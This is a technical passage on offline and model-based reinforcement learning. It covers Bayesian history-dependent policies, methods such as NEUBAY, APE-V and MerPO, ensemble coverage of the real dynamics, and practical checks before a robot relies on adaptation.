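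Researchers have developed the argument for policies that adapt from an episode's history mainly in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent can't check its models in the real environment.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

In offline learning, the agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded episodes. It lacks regular new data from the real environment, which is the main protection MB-MPO and ME-TRPO have against errors that their models share. Most offline methods are therefore *conservative*. They penalise actions missing from the data, or imagined steps on which the models disagree, and many also keep imagined rollouts short.

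Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, illustrate the drawback with an agent that learns to cross a city from recorded trips. Most trips follow the main roads, and a few take a side street that looks quicker. The recordings fit both a city where the side street is usually clear and one where it is often jammed. A conservative policy always takes the main roads, while a policy that trusts the few recordings always takes the side street and may get stuck. A better policy would start down the side street and turn back if it is jammed, but to do this it must be able to respond to what it finds.

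### The Bayesian objective

Let M stand for a possible environment and D for the dataset. The agent starts with a prior probability P(M) for each environment, and the data turn this into a posterior:

$$P(M|D)\propto P(M)\,P(D|M).$$

Two environments that behave identically in every recorded situation give the data the same probability. The data therefore can't favour one over the other, however much they differ elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues propose to maximise the expected return over all the environments that remain possible:

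$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big].$$

A strictly conservative method would instead maximise the return in the worst of these environments. If an ensemble of K models replaces the posterior, the Bayesian objective is the plain average return from the comparison of training objectives, except that the policy π may now depend on the whole history of the episode.

Maximising this average is like acting in an environment drawn afresh from the posterior for each episode, where the agent can see the full state but not which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge; the real environment is still a single, fixed one.

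During the episode, the agent can work out which environments fit what it observes. Let b(M) be its current belief, meaning the probability it gives to environment M. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the belief becomes

$$b'(M)\propto p_M(r,s'\,|\,s,a)\;b(M).$$

Each observed outcome raises the probability of the environments that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and this belief about the environments, not the rest of the history.

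### A two-armed example

As a made-up example, suppose a gambling machine has two arms and the agent has 100 pulls. The data show that one arm pays 0.5 per pull. The data contain no pulls of the other arm, which pays either 0.8 or 0.2 per pull, with equal probability.

Without memory, the agent earns 50 on average whatever it does, because the unseen arm also pays 0.5 on average. A policy with memory can pull the unseen arm once and keep whichever arm is better. If one pull reveals the arm's value, this policy earns on average

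$$\tfrac12(100\times0.8)+\tfrac12(0.2+99\times0.5)=\tfrac12(80+49.7)=64.85.$$

Trying a bad arm loses only 0.3, while finding a good one gains 30, so the unseen arm would be worth trying even if it had only a 1% chance of being good.

If each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the arm's value is the chance of a 1, a single pull can't show for certain whether the unseen arm is good. The belief that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one win and to 0.94 after two. Even a simple plan, which pulls the unseen arm five times and keeps it if it wins at least three, earns 62.6 on average.

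Now go back to the version in which one pull is conclusive, and suppose that the bad arm also ends the episode. Trying the unseen arm then earns, on average,

$$\tfrac12(80+0.2)=40.1,$$

which is less than the 50 from the known arm. The unseen arm would need at least a 62% chance of being good to be worth trying.

If the posterior includes this danger, the best policy under the Bayesian objective stays with the known arm and earns 50. If every model in the ensemble leaves the danger out, the agent expects 64.85, tries the unknown arm and earns 40.1. The models' disagreement does not reveal this error because they all share it.

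Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested learned agents on a similar problem with two arms. The data covered only one arm, which gave a reward half the time. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the unseen arm as for the known one. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always chose the known arm. Without the penalty, it tried the unseen arm before settling on one of the two. This reduced its reward slightly when the unseen arm was worse and increased it by much more when the unseen arm was clearly better.

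The same researchers prove that for some datasets the Bayesian policy outperforms the worst-case policy in the true environment. To do so, they construct a two-armed problem in which the data rarely include the better arm. The proof assumes that the posterior gives the true environment nonzero probability, which a finite ensemble of learned models does not guarantee.

### Why the best policy has a memory

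Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under the Bayesian objective is, in general, history-dependent, and that the best Markov policy can be far worse. Their proof uses a corridor with positions from −n to n. The agent starts in the middle and loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, which is at one end, but the data don't show which.

An agent with memory can walk n steps to the right and, if there is no exit, 2n steps back to the left. It leaves after n or 3n steps, so its average return is −2n. A Markov policy can't remember whether it has already been to the right-hand end. If it always goes right, it never finds an exit on the left, so it has to move partly at random. Its average return is provably at best about −n²/2, which for n = 20 is −200, compared with −40 for the agent with memory. An agent that moves left or right with equal chance needs about 1,200 steps on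 average for the same n.

A Markov policy would be optimal in either version of the corridor if the agent knew where the exit was. Memory is useful only because the agent is uncertain, and only if the history helps resolve that uncertainty. The theorem also concerns the average over the posterior, so it gives no guarantee for a real environment that the posterior leaves out.

### Adapting between value functions: APE-V

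Ghosh and colleagues considered a posterior over dynamics models too hard to learn accurately in most applications. Their method, APE-V, instead trains an ensemble of value functions, each estimating future returns under a different guess about the environment. The policy receives the current state and a weight for each value function. The weights start equal and serve as the belief.

After each real step, APE-V checks how well each value function's estimate fits the reward received and its own estimate for the next state. It multiplies that function's weight by $e^{-\text{error}^2}$ and rescales the weights to add to 1. For example, if two value functions start with weights of 0.5 and have errors of 0 and 1, their new weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The policy then favours actions to which the better-fitting function gives high values. Training covers many possible sets of weights, so the policy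 can use whichever set the episode produces.

In one test, the agent had to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked. A photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck indicated which door was open. A deterministic Markov policy that misclassifies the photograph keeps trying the same locked door until time runs out. APE-V had the highest success rate of the methods tested, and it often got out even when only one of its five value functions had classified the photograph correctly.

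Switching on adaptation only for the test, in an ensemble trained without it, also gave a large improvement, but training for adaptation gave a larger one. The conservative version did worse than a single value function. It sometimes stood still without trying any door, because every useful move had a low value under at least one function.

In other tests the gains were smaller. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a conservative method. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. Ghosh and colleagues describe the improvement as relatively minor on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets that includes many from simulated robots. They suspect that these datasets rarely leave several clearly different strategies open. In one walker task, however, the policy earned more reward when it changed the weights during the episode than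 when they were fixed on any one value function.

### Adapting between dynamics models: MAPLE, MoDAP and NEUBAY

MAPLE (2021) is closer to MB-MPO because it trains a policy, a recurrent network, on an ensemble of dynamics models. It remains conservative, since it penalises uncertain predictions and stops rollouts when the state reaches fixed limits. MoDAP (2024) removes the penalty and keeps adjusting the models during policy training so that they stay different from one another. Both methods limit imagined rollouts to 20 steps or fewer.

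Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, follows the Bayesian objective more closely. It works as follows.

1. Train 100 models on the dataset, each predicting both the next state and the reward, and then freeze them.
2. Pick a real state from anywhere in the dataset, together with the history that led to it, and pick one model at random.
3. Continue the episode in that model. The recurrent policy chooses each action from the recorded history and everything imagined since.
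4. Stop when the episode ends or when the models' disagreement exceeds a threshold.
5. Train the policy on a mixture of real and imagined episodes, and return to step 2.

Like MB-MPO, NEUBAY keeps the same model for a whole rollout, so the policy has a single environment to identify. Its recurrent network learns to keep whatever information about the past helps it earn more reward, which should include clues about which model it is in, but NEUBAY doesn't calculate a belief over the models.

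Unlike MB-MPO's inner step, the network can use state changes as well as rewards. Its memory must last up to 1,000 steps, which is difficult for older recurrent networks, so NEUBAY uses a newer design built for long sequences. NEUBAY also stores full histories and recomputes the memory from them, whereas MAPLE and MoDAP reuse saved memory states, which go out of date as the network changes.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL datasets for the half-cheetah, hopper and walker, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained by SAC in the real environment scores 100. The best conservative method, VIPO, averaged 83.6, while MoDAP averaged 74.5 and MAPLE 61.3. NEUBAY was further behind on other benchmarks. On NeoRL's robot tasks it scored 64.7, and VIPO, again the best competing method, scored 73.3. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, NEUBAY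 scored 28.8 and the best competing model-based method scored 64.9. NEUBAY had the highest mean score yet on 7 of 33 datasets, but only three of those improvements were statistically significant.

### Why long rollouts can help

NEUBAY's rollouts often last for hundreds of steps, whereas MBPO and many other methods keep them short to limit the build-up of errors. The reason for this lies in how the agent estimates long-term returns. Let Q be a network's estimate of the return from a given point onwards. After a rollout of H steps, training moves the estimate for the starting point towards

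$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\text{end of the rollout}),$$

where $\hat r$ is a reward predicted by the model.

The last term is the risky one because the policy favours actions with high estimates, and so tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. The rollout may also end in a situation for which training has never updated Q. An offline agent, unlike one trained with MBPO, gets no new real experience to correct such estimates.

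A longer rollout gives this term less weight. If Q is too high by 100 at the end of the rollout and γ is 0.99, the error adds 95 to the target after 5 steps but only 7.6 after 256. Ni and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor of $\gamma^H$, but it compares Q with the policy's return inside the model, so it leaves out the model's own errors. Long rollouts make the agent depend less on Q and more on the model.

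NEUBAY therefore needs to control the model's errors. One safeguard is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size and so limits how far a single prediction can move the state. The imagined state can then drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a test with the half-cheetah, predictions without layer normalisation diverged after about 10 steps. Predictions that stay within the limit can still be wrong.

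The other safeguard is the threshold on disagreement, which Ni and colleagues set at the largest disagreement in the dataset. When they lowered it to the 90th percentile of those values, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Across all the benchmarks, scores were close to zero on 16 datasets, and the estimated returns were far above the real ones. This is strong evidence for their explanation, although they kept the other settings that had worked best with long rollouts, which may exaggerate the difference.

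Long rollouts can also work without a neutral Bayesian objective. Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, a conservative method that penalises uncertainty and successfully simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps. NEUBAY's success with long rollouts is therefore not in itself evidence for adaptation.

### How much the history adds

To measure the value of memory, Ni and colleagues trained a version of NEUBAY with a Markov policy. In separate tests, they used fewer models or added a penalty for disagreement among the models. The table gives average scores for only the AntMaze and Adroit (object-handling) tasks on which the scores were not zero.

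| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Markov policy | 20 models | 5 models | Mild penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 80.4 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 66.8 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 3.2 | 12.0 |

Memory adds about 4 points to NEUBAY's score on D4RL locomotion and 6 on Adroit, but on NeoRL the Markov policy, which has no memory, scores 2 points higher. On D4RL, reducing the ensemble from 100 models to 5 lowers the score more than removing memory does. Even without memory, NEUBAY scores well above MAPLE, which has memory. Most of NEUBAY's advantage over MAPLE therefore seems to come from its other features, such as the larger ensemble and longer rollouts.

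AntMaze is the exception, since removing the memory there reduces the score almost to zero. Reward is rare in these mazes, and the history may help the robot learn how it moves or keep track of what it has already tried. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but one could test them by erasing the memory partway through an episode or replacing it with a memory from a different model. Although memory matters most on AntMaze, NEUBAY is still weak there compared with the best methods.

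The small effect elsewhere is consistent with the Bayesian argument. The test robots have the same dynamics as the robots in the data, and their state fully describes their motion. If the models make similar predictions in the states a good policy visits, the policy can learn little more from the history.

### Which datasets suit adaptation

Ni and colleagues group the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by coverage, meaning how varied the recorded states and actions are. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of the 7 with better behaviour and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with better behaviour but narrow coverage.

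The first result fits the two-armed example, where poor data leave room for a better, untried action. The weakness on narrow data is a warning that if the recorded policy hardly varied its actions, the models have little evidence about what other actions do. The environments they represent may then not include anything close to the real one.

On Hopper-medium, a dataset collected with a moderately good policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2, about half the best competing score of 110.8. Adding a penalty on disagreement, which makes the policy more cautious, raised its score to 105.8. This change alone would lift NEUBAY's D4RL average to about 84, slightly above VIPO's. But the best size of penalty differed between datasets, and a strong penalty lowered the score on six of eight datasets collected with poor policies. On AntMaze, every penalty tested lowered the score sharply.

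For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate of the memory in NEUBAY's policy and the proportion of real data by testing finished policies in the true environment. Many offline studies do this, including those behind the competing methods, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair, but the procedure as a whole was not offline. On a physical robot, each candidate setting would need a trial, and a bad setting could cause a crash. The researchers suggest choosing the settings with the learned models instead, but this would bring back the risk of trusting a model's mistakes.

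### Using the belief to plan

A policy can make use of an episode's history only if it learned during training how to respond to it. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a planner that can work out a response during the episode. A recurrent network summarises the recent history as a probability distribution over a hidden variable m, which represents the possible dynamics. The planner draws several values of m from this distribution and simulates candidate action sequences under each. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns, and carries out the first action of the result before planning again.

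An existing offline policy suggests the candidate actions, so the method can be added to almost any policy. Across five kinds of policy and 15 datasets, it raised scores by an average of 11.6%. LOOP, a planner that does not maintain a belief, raised them by 5.3%. Planning with several values of m takes more computation, so Jeong and colleagues also tested LOOP with 16 times as many samples. On one walker dataset, LOOP then reached 83.2 and the new method 93.6, but on two hopper datasets they were almost equal.

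Planning also helped MAPLE, which had already learned to adapt. When the half-cheetah had to run up a hill that was not in the training data, MAPLE's average return rose from 327 to 950 with LOOP and to 1,224 with the belief-based planner. A recurrent policy can therefore fail to adapt well even when a planner could find better actions. However, the belief-based planner also penalises action sequences on which the models disagree about the return, so it is not purely risk-neutral.

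### When the state is hidden as well

Memory is also useful when an agent can't see the full state. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study simulated robots controlled by several agents, each of which sees only part of the robot. They infer the full state from recorded observations and actions, then train an ensemble of models on the inferred states. Each imagined episode takes place in one model, as in NEUBAY, and every agent acts on its own history.

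The method outscored all three methods it was compared with in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and dataset. Simple imitation did better on the hopper and walker when the recorded behaviour came from experts. These tests can't show how much the agents gain from identifying the right model, because the agents would need memory to make up for missing observations even if the model were perfect.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound on the regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return of the learned policy. If the average error of the models shrinks in proportion to the number N of recorded transitions, the expected regret is at most

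$$2R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C\,K}{(1-\gamma)\,N}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ sets the scale of the returns, and K is a constant for how quickly the models improve. As in Ross and Bagnell's bound, C measures how much more often the relevant policies visit some situations than those situations appear in the data. Four times as much data halves the bound, but only if C stays the same. If the data never include a situation that the best policy needs, C is unbounded and the guarantee no longer holds. A large dataset of nearly identical episodes may therefore be less useful than a smaller, more varied one, which is consistent with NEUBAY's weakness on narrow data.

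### Conservatism or adaptation

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue for adaptation more broadly. They observe that policies trained offline increasingly go on to learn from new experience, through memory, planning or further training. For such policies, they argue that offline training should produce an *adaptive prior*, a starting policy that remembers what has happened, still tries some uncertain actions, and can recover when they fail. Conservative training may make a useful action so unlikely that the agent never rediscovers it. They cite evidence from language models that later reinforcement learning often mostly changes how frequently a model uses behaviours it already has.

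Ni and colleagues also set out the conservative reply, that estimates for actions outside the data are unreliable and tend to be too high, so an agent that acts on them may do damage before it has learned anything. On this view, offline training should provide a safe and stable policy, and adaptation can come later, when real experience is available. Ni and colleagues accept this where later experience is plentiful, but argue that an agent with only a few attempts needs to be prepared in advance. They also accept that some conservatism may be necessary, and the NEUBAY paper recommends bringing back penalties where safety is critical.

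The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider how much reward a failed attempt loses. In the two-armed example, exploring was clearly right when a wasted pull lost 0.3, but caution was right when the bad arm ended the episode and the same pull lost 49.8. Disagreement between models does not distinguish these cases, because it measures how uncertain the outcome is, not whether the agent can recover from it. A uniform penalty on disagreement therefore discourages harmless experiments as well as dangerous ones.

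Existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with experience, so they do little to settle the question. Ni and colleagues propose testing each policy over several episodes in the same environment and letting it keep its memory between episodes. Some environments would match the data and others would differ from it.

This can change which policy is best. Suppose the agent in the two-armed example has two episodes of 100 pulls, and a bad arm ends only the current episode. If the unknown arm is good, the agent earns 160. If it is bad, the agent earns 0.2 in the first episode and 50 in the second. Trying the unknown arm therefore earns 105.1 on average, compared with 100 for always choosing the known arm, so it is worthwhile here even though it was a mistake with a single episode. If a bad arm breaks the robot, there is no second episode, and the average falls to 80.1.

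## When the real dynamics lie outside the training models

Methods that train for adaptation prepare a policy or controller for a limited set of environments and rely on the real one resembling something in that set. Clavera and colleagues argue that wide disagreement among the models helps meet this condition by "increasing the likelihood of the real dynamics to lie" within the range the models represent. They predict, but do not test, that the policy will then fine-tune faster than one trained from scratch or by any other model-based method.

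### Does disagreement make coverage likelier?

Take the prediction of a single number, such as a robot's speed, and call the true value *covered* if it lies between the lowest and the highest of the five predictions. Suppose that each model's error is the sum of a shared error b and an independent, normally distributed individual error with standard deviation σ. The ensemble misses the truth only if all five models err in the same direction, so

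$$P(\text{covered})=1-\Phi(b/\sigma)^5-\Phi(-b/\sigma)^5,$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With no shared error, the probability of coverage is 94%, however much the models disagree. It falls to 58% if the shared error b equals the disagreement σ, and to 11% if b is twice σ. Coverage therefore depends on the ratio of shared error to disagreement. If the disagreement doubles while the shared error stays the same, coverage can rise from 11% to 58%, as Clavera and colleagues' argument requires. If both double, coverage doesn't change. Both tend to grow far from the data, because networks of the same design extrapolate in similar ways. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while the disagreement fell.

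Poor performance also doesn't guarantee disagreement. In the dynamics bottleneck, the models can come to agree about mediocre behaviour while the policy remains poor.

Covering one number is a weak requirement. For a robot with 18 state variables, even models with no shared error would cover all 18 at once only 31% of the time, if the errors in different variables are independent. The policy may be unprepared even when every variable is covered. Suppose one model is right about how the left foot grips but wrong about the right foot, and another is right only about the right foot. If no model is right about both feet, adapting to either of these two teaches the policy to compensate for a fault the real robot doesn't have.

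On the other hand, a policy can succeed even when the real dynamics lie outside the models' range. If the models predict speeds between 2.4 and 2.6 metres per second and the robot runs at 2.0, the same gait may still be best. The EPOpt hopper policy worked with torso masses it had never trained on, and MB-MPO learned to move forwards even though the added offsets pushed all its models in the same direction. The policy needs to adapt only when the best behaviour changes, and it must then be able to reach the new behaviour. In the quadratic example, one step was not enough to do so.

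Adding more models helps only if they vary in the ways that the real dynamics differ from them. Zhang, Tei and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Self-Adaptive System*, apply MAML to models that experts build by hand. They state that with enough candidate models, the policy can adapt quickly even to models it has never seen. In their example, a robot has to cross a building. Its 18 training models combine three maps, two motor speeds and three goals, and the maps have location B, location C or both blocked. The robot then finds location A blocked, but none of the maps has a blockage there. The policy may still cope if it has learned a general way round obstacles. In a case study on a robotic system, the method needed 0.63% of the replanning time of a method that evolves its policy online, and it found the best policy in most cases.

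### Tests beyond the training range

In a simulator, researchers can choose how far the test dynamics lie outside the training range. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*, Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) reversed the controls of some joints, so that a command to bend a joint straightened it. The half-cheetah always trained with three of its first five joints reversed, and was tested with the sixth and two others reversed. The ant trained with four of its first seven joints reversed, and the eighth was always reversed in its tests.

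The MIER method trains a dynamics model that takes five extra numbers, called the *context*, as input. In a new task, gradient steps adjust the context until the model predicts recent transitions well, and the policy then receives the new context. On an unfamiliar task, the model may fit the data but arrive at a context that the policy hasn't learned to use. MIER therefore trains the policy further by *relabelling* old data. It takes stored states from all the training tasks, lets the policy choose new actions, and uses the adapted model to predict the next states and rewards. Each prediction starts from a real state and covers one step, so errors don't build up.

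MIER received 400 transitions (two episodes) from each new fault. On the half-cheetah it did better than GrBAL, MAML and PEARL (a method that infers a compact description of the task from recent experience), even without relabelling. On the ant, it needed relabelling to beat PEARL. In other tests, which changed the target speed or direction, every method's returns fell as the tasks moved further from the training range. All these results come from three random seeds.

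Mendonca and colleagues argue that gradient descent can keep improving the model on any task, however unfamiliar. But in the tests with reversed joints, they adjusted only the five-number context for ten steps and kept the network's weights fixed. The context can represent only differences that the network has learned to use. The results show that training with some joints reversed carries over to reversing another joint, a fault fairly similar to those in training.

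Another remedy is to choose harder training tasks. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, search for the task on which a dynamics model misleads the agent most. Their tasks share the same real dynamics and differ only in the reward, for example in the velocity at which an ant should run. Let ψ stand for the task, $\hat\theta$ for the best policy according to the model, and θ* for the best policy in reality. The cost of trusting the model is

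$$L(\psi)=J^{\text{real}}_\psi(\theta^*)-J^{\text{real}}_\psi(\hat\theta).$$

AdMRL calculates how this shortfall in reward changes with the task parameters ψ, moves to a task where it is larger, and collects real data there to correct the model. In one experiment, target velocities ranged from −3 to 3 along each axis in training and from −5 to 5 in testing. AdMRL's worst-case shortfall was much smaller than that of the same approach with randomly chosen training tasks, and its dynamics model predicted the unfamiliar movements more accurately.

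This experiment resembles the problem of model bias, because the robot stays the same and only the states it visits are new. It suggests that data from states where the model's mistakes hurt performance can improve the model somewhat beyond those states. AdMRL also beat MAML and PEARL within the training range, with far less experience, but it had the advantage of being given each new task's reward function.

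A policy that must allow for more possibilities takes longer to find the right one. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train several policies, one for the original tasks and the others for progressively larger shifts. For each size of shift, an adversary picks the hardest mix of tasks within a set KL divergence of the original mix. At test time, an algorithm tries out the policies and gradually settles on the one with the highest return. In a simplified analysis, preparing for a shift four times too large can hurt performance about as much as preparing for one four times too small.

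One of their tests had a simulated robot find a target in wind. Training wind speeds ran from 0 to 0.05, and test speeds went up to 0.09. The method, DiAMetR, matched or outperformed three other meta-learning methods, and its lead grew with the shift, although its own returns also fell. Choosing among the policies by trial worked better than fixing one size of shift in advance. The trials took 250 episodes of 25 steps, or 6,250 steps in all, far more experience than a single gradient step normally uses. (The competing methods had the same 250 episodes for fine-tuning.)

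DiAMetR simulates winds stronger than those in training with a learned dynamics model of the form $f(s,a)+Wz$, where z describes the wind. This form builds in the researchers' knowledge that wind adds the same amount to the movement in every state, so a larger z gives a plausible stronger wind. It can't represent a slipping foot, which affects some states and not others.

Hard cases can also be rare ones inside the training range. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) aims to maximise the average return on the worst 5% of tasks, an objective similar to EPOpt's. Discarding all but the worst tasks in each batch failed on every version of the half-cheetah tested. The paper's main method, RoML, keeps all the data but trains on hard tasks more often, shifting task selection towards the fifth of tasks on which the policy has just done worst. The table gives average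 returns on the worst 5% of 1,000 test tasks over 30 seeds. VariBAD is the underlying meta-learning method, in which the policy keeps a running estimate of its current task. "Body" means that mass, head size and damping all varied.

| Robot and what varied | VariBAD | VariBAD with RoML |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mass | 1,072 | 1,259 |
| Half-cheetah, body | 835 | 935 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,283 | 1,378 |
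| Humanoid, body | 1,290 | 1,365 |
| Ant, mass | 1,370 | 1,385 |
| Ant, body | 1,365 | 1,368 |

RoML improved performance on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 robot experiments, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 17%, and raised the average across all tasks in five. The heavy humanoid, for instance, learned to lean forward so that gravity helped it move. But the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so these results are little evidence of how RoML would perform on a robot heavier than any in the training range.

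### Which remedies an ensemble can use

Relabelling transfers most easily to an ensemble, because it needs only stored states and a dynamics model refitted to recent real data. Mendonca and colleagues point out that relabelling could improve a policy from any source. MB-MPO already does something similar when it refits its models after each round and resumes policy training. Relabelling on a deployed robot would amount to continuing this process, with one-step predictions in place of full imagined episodes.

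AdMRL also uses a learned model, but it needs a known family of rewards and real trials on every task it selects. An engineer whose robot has only one goal could invent practice goals to find the model's weaknesses.

RoML, as published, adjusts the distribution of parameters such as mass, so it needs a simulator with known parameters or direct control over the real conditions. A simpler version could give extra weight to the ensemble members with the lowest returns, as a variant of DiAMetR does with existing training tasks. Such weighting would counter errors that make individual models too optimistic, but it can't remove an error that all the models share.

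The variant of DiAMetR that generates tasks beyond the training range needs experience from several environments to learn how they vary. The differences among models of a single robot are accidental, so exaggerating them may move the models away from the robot's real dynamics as easily as towards them.

### When the meta-policy pulls the wrong way

Meta-learning can do harm if nothing holds the policy to behaviour known to work. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Regularization*, study agents that have only a fixed dataset for each task. Their method, MerPO, adapts a dynamics model to each dataset, then trains a policy for each task and a shared *meta-policy* that guides all of them.

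In a preliminary test, a penalty kept each task's policy close only to the meta-policy. The tasks were simulated walkers with different physical properties, and the recorded behaviour was good. Returns on test tasks fell as meta-training went on, even though the value estimates were deliberately pessimistic. The researchers' explanation is that a poor meta-policy drags the task policies below the quality of the recorded behaviour, no new experience corrects them, and the next meta-policy then learns from these worse policies.

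MerPO breaks the circle with a second penalty. If π is the policy for one task, $\pi_\beta$ the policy that collected its data and $\pi_c$ the meta-policy, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\lambda\alpha\,D(\pi,\pi_\beta)-\lambda(1-\alpha)\,D(\pi,\pi_c).$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the estimated return, D measures how far apart two policies are, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalties. The weight α (unrelated to MB-MPO's step size) divides the penalties between the data and the meta-policy. Setting α to 0 gives the version that failed, and the researchers mostly used 0.4. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting policy is very likely to improve on both $\pi_\beta$ and $\pi_c$.

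One experiment tested the penalty directly by supplying either a good meta-policy or a random one, with four seeds each. Given the good meta-policy, policies trained with α = 0 and α = 0.4 performed about equally well, and both clearly beat COMBO, an offline method without a meta-policy. Performance at α = 0 dropped sharply when the meta-policy was random, but performance at α = 0.4 stayed above COMBO's. Across four sets of meta-learning tasks, MerPO did as well as or better than earlier offline meta-learning methods.

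The harm came from following the meta-policy without restraint, not from the adapted dynamics model, since removing that model made MerPO much worse. MB-MPO normally has some protection against this because it keeps collecting real data, but a policy that adapts after training has ended may not. A similar penalty could keep that policy close to the last one that worked on the real robot.

### Checks before relying on adaptation

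The simplest check is to compare the models with real episodes held out of training. Holding out whole episodes is better than holding out scattered transitions, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. Each model can be started from a recorded state and given the recorded actions, and its error measured after one step and after longer stretches. Both the signed and the squared errors are worth averaging, separately for different kinds of movement. If the models consistently predict too much speed when the robot pushes hard, that bias will appear in the signed average.

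One can also count how often the real outcome of a single step falls within the ensemble's range. By the calculation above, five models with no shared error should cover each state variable about 94% of the time. Coverage near 58% would suggest that the shared error is as large as the individual errors. Sensor noise also lowers coverage, so one should first estimate the noise, for instance by repeating the same movement.

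MIER includes a check of this kind. It holds back 20% of the data from a new task and uses the adapted model to train the policy only if the model's loss on those data is below −3. That threshold depends on the units and the form of the model, so another robot would need its own.

The adaptation step should be tested separately in the real environment, because a policy can fail to improve even when the models are accurate. The returns after the step should come from fresh episodes, and there should be many of them, since chance can easily hide the result. If single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 200, a gain of 100 equals two standard errors only with 32 episodes before the step and 32 after it. The test is worth repeating with new adaptation data, since a gain may come from one lucky gradient estimate. A policy trained with MB-MPO's inner step size set to zero should go through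 the same procedure. If it gains as much and ends up as good, training for adaptation brought no benefit at test time. The robot should also keep a copy of the old policy in case the new one is worse.

A third check, best done in simulation, is to add the same fixed offset to every model's predictions, train the policy on those models, and test it in the simulator without the offset. This isolates the error the models share, unlike the separate offsets that Clavera and colleagues gave their models.

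A policy can't exploit a constant offset in speed, so a harder version applies the offset only when the motors push with more than half their maximum force, which rewards the policy for pushing too hard. The signed errors from the real episodes indicate how large the offset should be. If training fails with an offset of that size, adapting to the same five models is unlikely to be enough, and the engineer should first look for new data or a missing sensor reading that would correct the models.
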